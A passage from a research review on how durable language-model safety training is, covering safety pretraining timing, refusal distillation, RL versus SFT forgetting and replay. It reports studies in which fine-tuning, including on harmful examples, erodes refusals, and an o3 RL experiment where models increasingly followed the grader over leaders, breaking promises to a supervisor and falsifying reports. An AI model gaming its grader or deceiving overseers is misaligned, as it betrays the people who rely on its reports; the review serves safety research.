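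After the music training, all models predicted music text about equally well. After the chemistry training, those pretrained on more music text had forgotten less of it. The researchers found similar benefits with other combinations of data and in 1-billion-parameter models.

Because the models with early exposure had also seen more music text in total, Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment that used each music token only once, in either pretraining or post-training. Moving music text into pretraining made the models worse at music right after post-training but better at it after the chemistry training. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to put some music text in each stage. Most of the safety studies lack this comparison, which shows that timing can matter when the amount of data stays the same.

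According to Feng and colleagues, Baek and colleagues showed in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) that mixing post-training data into pretraining immediately improves performance on the target subject, compared with fine-tuning alone. Feng and colleagues add that the benefit can also be invisible at first and appear later.

They explain the result with the same kind of two-layer linear network that Springer and colleagues used to analyse overtraining. Some of the network's features are useful only for the post-training task. Others are useful for both pretraining and post-training, but at different strengths. As in the earlier analysis, a feature that is still at zero when pretraining ends stays at zero during post-training.

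Suppose a specialised feature has strength 20 in the post-training task, and pretraining lasts long enough for the network to learn features of strength 0.1 or more. If the pretraining data includes nothing from the post-training task, the feature has strength 0 there and the network doesn't learn it. If 1% of the data comes from that task, the feature has strength 0.01 × 20, or 0.2, and the network learns it. Post-training can then build on the specialised feature. Chemistry data never activates this feature, so later fine-tuning on chemistry leaves it unchanged. In a network without the feature, post-training has to adjust shared features, which the chemistry fine-tuning then changes again.

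This account applies to refusal only if refusal can have features that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change. Ponkshe and colleagues found that in conventionally trained chat models, safety shared its most influential directions with general learning. The account predicts this overlap in such models, so the finding doesn't count against it. Repeating their measurements on SafeLM would test whether safety pretraining gives refusal more separate features.

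### Early or late in pretraining

The studies disagree about when in pretraining safety material should come. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* varies the timing in 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens, using the data from Maini and colleagues. The models trained on only harmless pages until they were switched to a mixture that included the rewritten pages and refusals. The switch came at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

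With ordinary text generation, switching after 20% to 60% of pretraining gave the safest models both before and after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, switching after 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model needs a lot of practice to predict the harm marker reliably. The earliest start was best only with SafeBeam, although Feng and colleagues summarise the study as showing that earlier is better.

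A later start also meant less safety material. The model that switched after 60% of pretraining was trained on 240 billion tokens of the mixture, and the one that used it from the start was trained on 600 billion. The model with the most safety material was not always the safest, so the amount alone cannot explain the results. The researchers suggest that a model may learn deeper safety habits once it has a basic grasp of language. However, they appear to have run pretraining only once for each starting point, and results can differ by several percentage points between runs by chance.

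Starting the safety material early did not reduce ability. Average scores on seven tests were 37.2% when it started at the beginning of pretraining, 36.7% when it started after 20%, 35.6% when it started after 60%, and 36.1% with harmless pages only. Models given the material early complied with slightly more harmless requests under ordinary generation, but refused slightly more of them under SafeBeam.

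*Alignment Pretraining* makes a stronger case for adding safety material late. It compared adding 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI in a short extra stage at the very end with adding about 5.5 billion throughout. Before post-training, the late documents had the larger effect. After post-training, the model with late documents did nearly as well on about a tenth of the material, choosing the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model with documents throughout. In the final-window experiment on OLMo-2-1B, safety text also protected refusals better when it came last.

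These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because "late" means different things in different studies. In the timing study, a late start still left hundreds of billions of tokens to train on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the late stage was under 1% of the run. Feng and colleagues compared exposure during pretraining with exposure only afterwards, but did not compare early pretraining with late pretraining. The results favour including safety material before post-training, but give little reason to include it from the first token.

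A late stage is also far more practical because a developer can add it to an existing base model and try several versions without repeating pretraining. Model spec midtraining, proposed in 2026, uses this stage to train on documents about the model specification, the developer's written account of how the model should behave.

### Passing the safety on to other models

If safety pretraining makes refusals last, a developer might be able to transfer those lasting refusals to a model that didn't have safety pretraining. Shang and colleagues tried this with distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The teacher was SafeLM, and the students were SmolLM2-1.7B and two larger Llama models.

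The student wrote a continuation of a text from the safety data. At each position, the researchers trained it to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its next-token probabilities and the teacher's, counting only the student's most probable tokens. If the student gives a harmful continuation a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.05, and both give the rest to a safe continuation, the divergence is about 1.15. The student therefore learns most where its probabilities differ most from the teacher's in text it wrote itself, including partway through a reply, which ordinary safety examples rarely cover. About a third of the training signal came from ordinary instruction and safety data, to preserve the student's other abilities.

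The researchers then fine-tuned every model on school mathematics. The table shows average attack success on four sets of harmful requests and average ability before the mathematics training.

| Model and safety training | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM (teacher) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, ordinary | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, distilled | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
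| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, distilled | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, distilled | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

Distillation made refusals more durable in all three students and lowered average ability by at most a fraction of a point. It worked less well for the Llama models, which split text into tokens differently from the teacher, so the researchers had to match the two vocabularies.

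Two control experiments help explain the result. When the teacher had learned safety only in post-training, attack success in SmolLM2 rose to 15.8% after the mathematics training. When SafeLM was the teacher but the student learned from SafeLM's writing instead of its own, attack success rose to 15.5%. The benefit therefore required both a safety-pretrained teacher and corrections to the student's own writing.

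The safety distilled into SmolLM2 was weaker than SafeLM's. When the researchers replaced 10% of the mathematics examples with harmful ones and tested a different set of requests, attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time against the distilled SmolLM2 and 57.4% against the ordinary one. At 20% or more, the distilled model was no safer than the ordinary one, while SafeLM remained much safer. The main comparison also did not include a test of over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from the model being more cautious in general.

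### Would the benefit hold at trillions of tokens?

None of the safety-pretraining runs was heavily overtrained. Maini and colleagues used about 350 tokens per parameter, O'Brien and colleagues and *Alignment Pretraining* each used about 80, and Li and colleagues used about 60. Longer pretraining made OLMo-1B worse after fine-tuning only beyond 2,350 tokens per parameter.

Springer and colleagues found that after longer pretraining, fine-tuning does more damage to a model's ability to predict ordinary web text, which it learns in pretraining. Safe behaviour learned in pretraining could become more fragile in the same way. But if safety material appears throughout pretraining, a longer run also trains the model on more of it, which could strengthen the behaviour.

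SmolLM2-1.7B had trained on about 6,500 tokens per parameter, and its refusals still became more durable after distillation from SafeLM. This gives some reason for optimism, because very long pretraining evidently doesn't prevent a model from acquiring more durable safety. But we can't tell how the extra tokens affected durability by comparing SafeLM with SmolLM2, because their pretraining differed in both length and content.

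The amount of safety material needed for a longer run is also unknown. A developer might have to keep it at a fixed share of the text, or a fixed number of tokens might be enough. *Alignment Pretraining* leaves this question open. The linear network that Feng and colleagues analysed suggests that a fixed amount could work. Let *S* be the number of safety tokens, *D* the total number of tokens and β the strength of a feature in the safety data. Spread evenly through pretraining, the safety data gives the feature a strength of β*S*/*D*. The network takes a time roughly proportional to 1/strength to learn a feature, and the time available is proportional to *D*. It therefore learns the feature if

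*D* × (β*S*/*D*) = β*S*

is large enough. The total length cancels out, because a longer run dilutes the safety data but also gives the network more time to learn from it.

This calculation assumes a constant learning rate and a feature that no other data disturbs. Neither condition holds for the whole of a real training run. In the final-window experiment, the same amount of safety text did less after more pretraining, which suggests that its share of the data may matter. Keeping documents about well-behaved AI at 1% of a 15-trillion-token run would take 150 billion tokens, far more than the 5.5 billion that *Alignment Pretraining* used, which would make up less than 0.04% of the run.

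## Does the kind and amount of post-training matter?

Much of the evidence that safety training is shallow or brittle comes from models with brief post-training. The LIMA model was fine-tuned on about 750,000 tokens, and Springer and colleagues stopped after one round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Many developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning (RL), which in a few models has reportedly used more computation than pretraining. RL tends to damage a model's existing abilities less than SFT does. It is less clear whether RL also makes refusals deeper or more durable, and a long run can change a model's behaviour in ways that refusal counts don't measure.

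### How large post-training has become

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* said that AI companies generally spent little on RL, especially compared with pretraining. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. DeepSeek considers insufficient post-training compute one of the main weaknesses of open models, so its own share was probably high for an open model at the time.

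The highest figures come from Cursor, which makes a code editor and the models inside it. According to the marketing firm Digital Applied, Cursor scaled RL 20 times further for Composer 1.5 than for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model, and used more computation for post-training than had gone into pretraining. A newsletter article, *Model Drop* (2026), reports that 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own training. If the other 15% was the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, the open model it started from, Cursor's training used almost six times as much computation as that pretraining. Both figures are second-hand and describe a company that built on someone else's base model. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch, which may lower post-training's share.

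Post-training therefore seems to have grown faster than pretraining since mid-2025, though from a small base. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe the leading companies as focused on scaling RL while they continue to refine pretraining. This trend may not continue. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale* that RL gives poor returns on extra computation and helps mostly by letting models reason for longer.

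Two studies examine how a developer should divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) predicts that the best RL share first rises and then falls, and that pretraining always takes the largest share.

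Shen and colleagues also found that models with longer pretraining improved faster under RL, both in chess and in a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. This is evidence against a loss of plasticity over that range, but pretraining for the mathematics model stopped at about 200 tokens per parameter, far short of heavy overtraining.

When RL compute is given as a share of pretraining compute, it is hard to compare with pretraining token counts because the two methods use different amounts of compute per token. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* estimates that GRPO, a common RL method, takes about 10*N* operations per token for a model with *N* parameters: 2*N* to generate the token, 6*N* to train on it and 2*N* to compare the model with a frozen copy. Pretraining takes about 6*N* per token. An RL run that used 10% as much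 compute as pretraining on 15 trillion tokens would therefore cover about 900 billion tokens.

Only part of that would be safety training. DeepSeek's post-training covers mathematics, programming, search and other skills as well as human preferences. Once a model has learned to refuse, most of a long RL run trains it on something else, which could erode its refusals as a customer's fine-tuning does. DeepSeek tries to prevent this by training reasoning, agent tasks and alignment together in a single RL stage, so that no later stage can overwrite an earlier one.

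### Why RL forgets less than SFT

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They used SFT and RL, with dozens of settings for each, and compared models that scored the same on the new task. Scores on older tests were almost unchanged after RL but much lower after SFT. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop on the older tests.

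Their explanation starts from the fact that most tasks have many good solutions. SFT trains the model on replies from a fixed dataset, which may be very different from what the model would have written. RL trains it on its own replies, so it mostly shifts probability among replies the model already gives.

Suppose a question has two acceptable replies, A and B, and one wrong reply, C. A policy assigns a probability to each reply. The table shows an invented starting policy and two candidate policies that give an acceptable reply equally often. The last two rows give the Kullback–Leibler divergence in each direction, since its value depends on which policy comes first in the formula.

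| | Starting policy | Near candidate | Far candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A (right) | 0.40 | 0.784 | 0.01 |
| Reply B (right) | 0.10 | 0.196 | 0.97 |
| Reply C (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Share of right replies | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| D(new, start) | 0 | 0.60 | 2.10 |
| D(start, new) | 0 | 1.27 | 2.86 |

RL leads to the near candidate. The model initially writes A four times as often as B, so RL rewards A that much more often, and the ratio stays at four to one. SFT leads to the far candidate if the people who wrote the examples happened to prefer B.

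Shenfeld and colleagues proved a general version of this for rewards of 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, RL converges to the policy with the smallest D(new, start) among the perfectly correct policies available to the model. In the example, that policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, with a divergence of log 2, or 0.69.

They also found that divergence on the new task, D(start, new), predicts forgetting of the old ones. In a small image-recognition experiment, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well, accounting for 34% to 58% of the variation in the image experiment.

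How much a model forgets seems to depend more on the source of the training replies than on the algorithm. On the chemistry task, a version of RL that learned only from correct replies preserved old abilities about as well as full RL. A preference method that also used wrong replies, but took all its replies from outside the model, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In the image experiment, SFT on the labels closest to the starting model caused even less forgetting than RL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting with RL than with SFT across several datasets, model families and sizes. A low learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but then the model never reached the same score on the new task.

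Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether models kept their general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding ability, but not whether they kept refusing. Lu and colleagues found that training models on arithmetic with RL can weaken refusals. A fair test of whether RL weakens refusals less than SFT would require training the same model to the same accuracy with each method.

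### Does staying close mean a shallower safety change?

RL tends to find solutions close to the model it starts from. This could protect refusals when developers use RL for later training, but could also keep the change shallow when they use it to teach refusal in the first place.

Suppose a base model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 10% of the time, and always finishes safely after doing so. The smallest change that makes it refuse every time raises the probability of that opening from 0.1 to 1. The divergence of the new model from the base model, D(new, start), is log 10, or about 2.30. All of it comes from the opening, because the rest of the refusal stays as the base model would have written it.

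A second policy might also change the body of the refusal by always using ten particular words, each of which has a probability of one half under the base model. That adds 10 × log 2, or about 6.9, to the divergence. A grader that checks only whether the model refused would score both policies the same, so RL should favour the first. If the theorem carries over to real safety training, RL with such a grader should change only the first few tokens, which is the pattern Qi and colleagues found in chat models. This is an inference that nobody has tested by comparing the depth of refusals taught with RL and SFT.

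A different reward could produce a deeper change. Developers might score the reasons a model gives for refusing, or start some training replies partway through a harmful answer and reward the model for recovering. RL can also make rare behaviour more common. Shen and colleagues found that, on hard chess puzzles, RL brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent after SFT, though it also reinforced some wrong moves.

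A network can also change a lot internally while its output changes little. In the image experiment, shifts in internal activity explained only about half of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL's changes to the weights were no longer sparse when they stored the weights more precisely, so they attributed earlier reports that RL changes only a small share of the weights to rounding.

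Nguyen and colleagues compared the internal refusal mechanisms produced by three training methods. No single method spread refusal widely through the network, preserved general ability and also left refusal easy to correct with small edits. They excluded RL on a model's own outputs because its training data changes as the model changes, and whether RL would do better is unknown.

### Olmo 3 7B, stage by stage

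The released versions of Olmo 3 7B show how safety changes during a modern post-training sequence. The developers made two branches from one base model: an Instruct branch for ordinary chat and a Think branch that writes out its reasoning before answering. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested each stage on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. The table gives the share of final answers that a judge model labelled unsafe.

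| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT produced most of the improvement. The rate rose after DPO in both branches. This fits the finding that preference training on replies the model didn't generate causes about as much forgetting as SFT, but the content of the preference data could explain the rise equally well. RL lowered the rate in three of the four columns.

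The rise from 3.0% to 3.9% in the Instruct branch is a difference of four replies. The same SFT model scored 3.9% when the researchers reran it with the same settings, so SORRY-Bench alone gives no evidence of a net loss. The AILuminate evidence is stronger, because unsafe answers roughly doubled, from 58 to 118, while the repeat run moved the SFT score only from 4.8% to 5.4%. SORRY-Bench's own judge, which applies a different standard, also found a rise, from 14.2% after SFT to 24.1% at the end. The Instruct branch probably lost some safety after SFT, but it kept most of its improvement over the base model.

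The Think branch was less safe than the Instruct branch at every stage, but it had different training data as well as longer reasoning. Writing out reasoning may itself raise the rate of unsafe answers. When the researchers switched on the reasoning mode of four Qwen3 models without changing their weights, that rate rose by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the smallest increase could be chance.

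Five more versions went straight from the base model to RL, with no SFT. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench varied enormously with the task.

| RL task | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 10.3% |
| Mixture of tasks | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General chat | 55.7% |

RL can make a model much safer or much less safe than its base, depending on the task. The comparison with the base model's 39.0% is rough because the researchers tested the base model with plain text and the others in a chat format. The models also had no safety training before RL, so the results don't show how well trained refusals survive it.

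### What a long RL run can change

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that RL can change whose wishes a model follows. It studied four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

A model that has learned to do what its developers want will behave like one that has learned to do what the automatic grader in RL rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks while company leaders want honesty; in the other's, the grader rewards honesty while the leaders want tasks finished. Neither set included examples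 of a model behaving either way.

Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. At the early checkpoint, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing tasks broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. At the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

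Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, using harmless coding style choices such as single or double quotation marks. Over the course of the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader when the documents set it against users or company leaders, but the results changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other. This suggests a change in what the models tend to act on, and not just in their style of reply.

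It also suggests another way safe behaviour could be brittle. If a model refuses because it expects a grader to reward refusal, new information about the grader could change its behaviour without any training on harmful replies. But Højmark and colleagues did not test refusals. They studied only one RL run, most of their tasks were short, and safety training during the run might have changed the outcome.

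These findings are compatible with RL's tendency to find nearby solutions, because the theorem compares policies that earn the same reward and does not limit how far a model moves in total. Over a long RL run on many tasks, attending to the grader may be one of the more accessible ways to score well.

### Replaying earlier data

Developers who mix earlier training data into fine-tuning, a method called replay, usually want to protect old abilities. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also help with the new task.

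Researchers trained 150-million-parameter models on about 4 billion tokens in total, mostly web text, with 4 million tokens from a target subject. They varied how much fresh web text they mixed into fine-tuning, shortening pretraining to keep the total constant. The right amount of this web text lowered the loss on all three target subjects. To do as well, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much target data for general instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code.

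Replay helped most when the target subject was rare in pretraining. When three quarters of the target data had already appeared in pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. In 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque.

Kotha and Liang did not test safety, so we can only infer the effect on refusals. During safety training, replay might help a model learn to refuse, especially if its pretraining text contained few refusals. Replay should also help preserve general abilities, so a developer could train harder on safety without losing more of them.

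Later on, replaying ordinary web text could work against safety, because it teaches the behaviour of a base model, which is much less safe. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, web text that followed the safety text removed its benefit, although the model had not yet learned to refuse. Højmark and colleagues left pretraining text out of their document training because earlier researchers had used such text to make newly taught facts less prominent. It might weaken a newly trained refusal in a similar way.

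Replaying data from the previous stage is more promising, because that data can include refusals. Kotha and Liang did something similar for web navigation, replaying general instructions instead of web pages. The few post-training examples that Li and colleagues mixed into their mathematics data may have helped in the same way.

A direct test would train three copies of one safety-tuned model on the same harmless task, one without replay, one with web text mixed in, and one with examples from the model's earlier post-training mixed in. If all three copies reached the same score on the task, comparing their refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests would show which kind of replay protects safety. Repeating the test on checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining would show whether heavily pretrained models need more replay.
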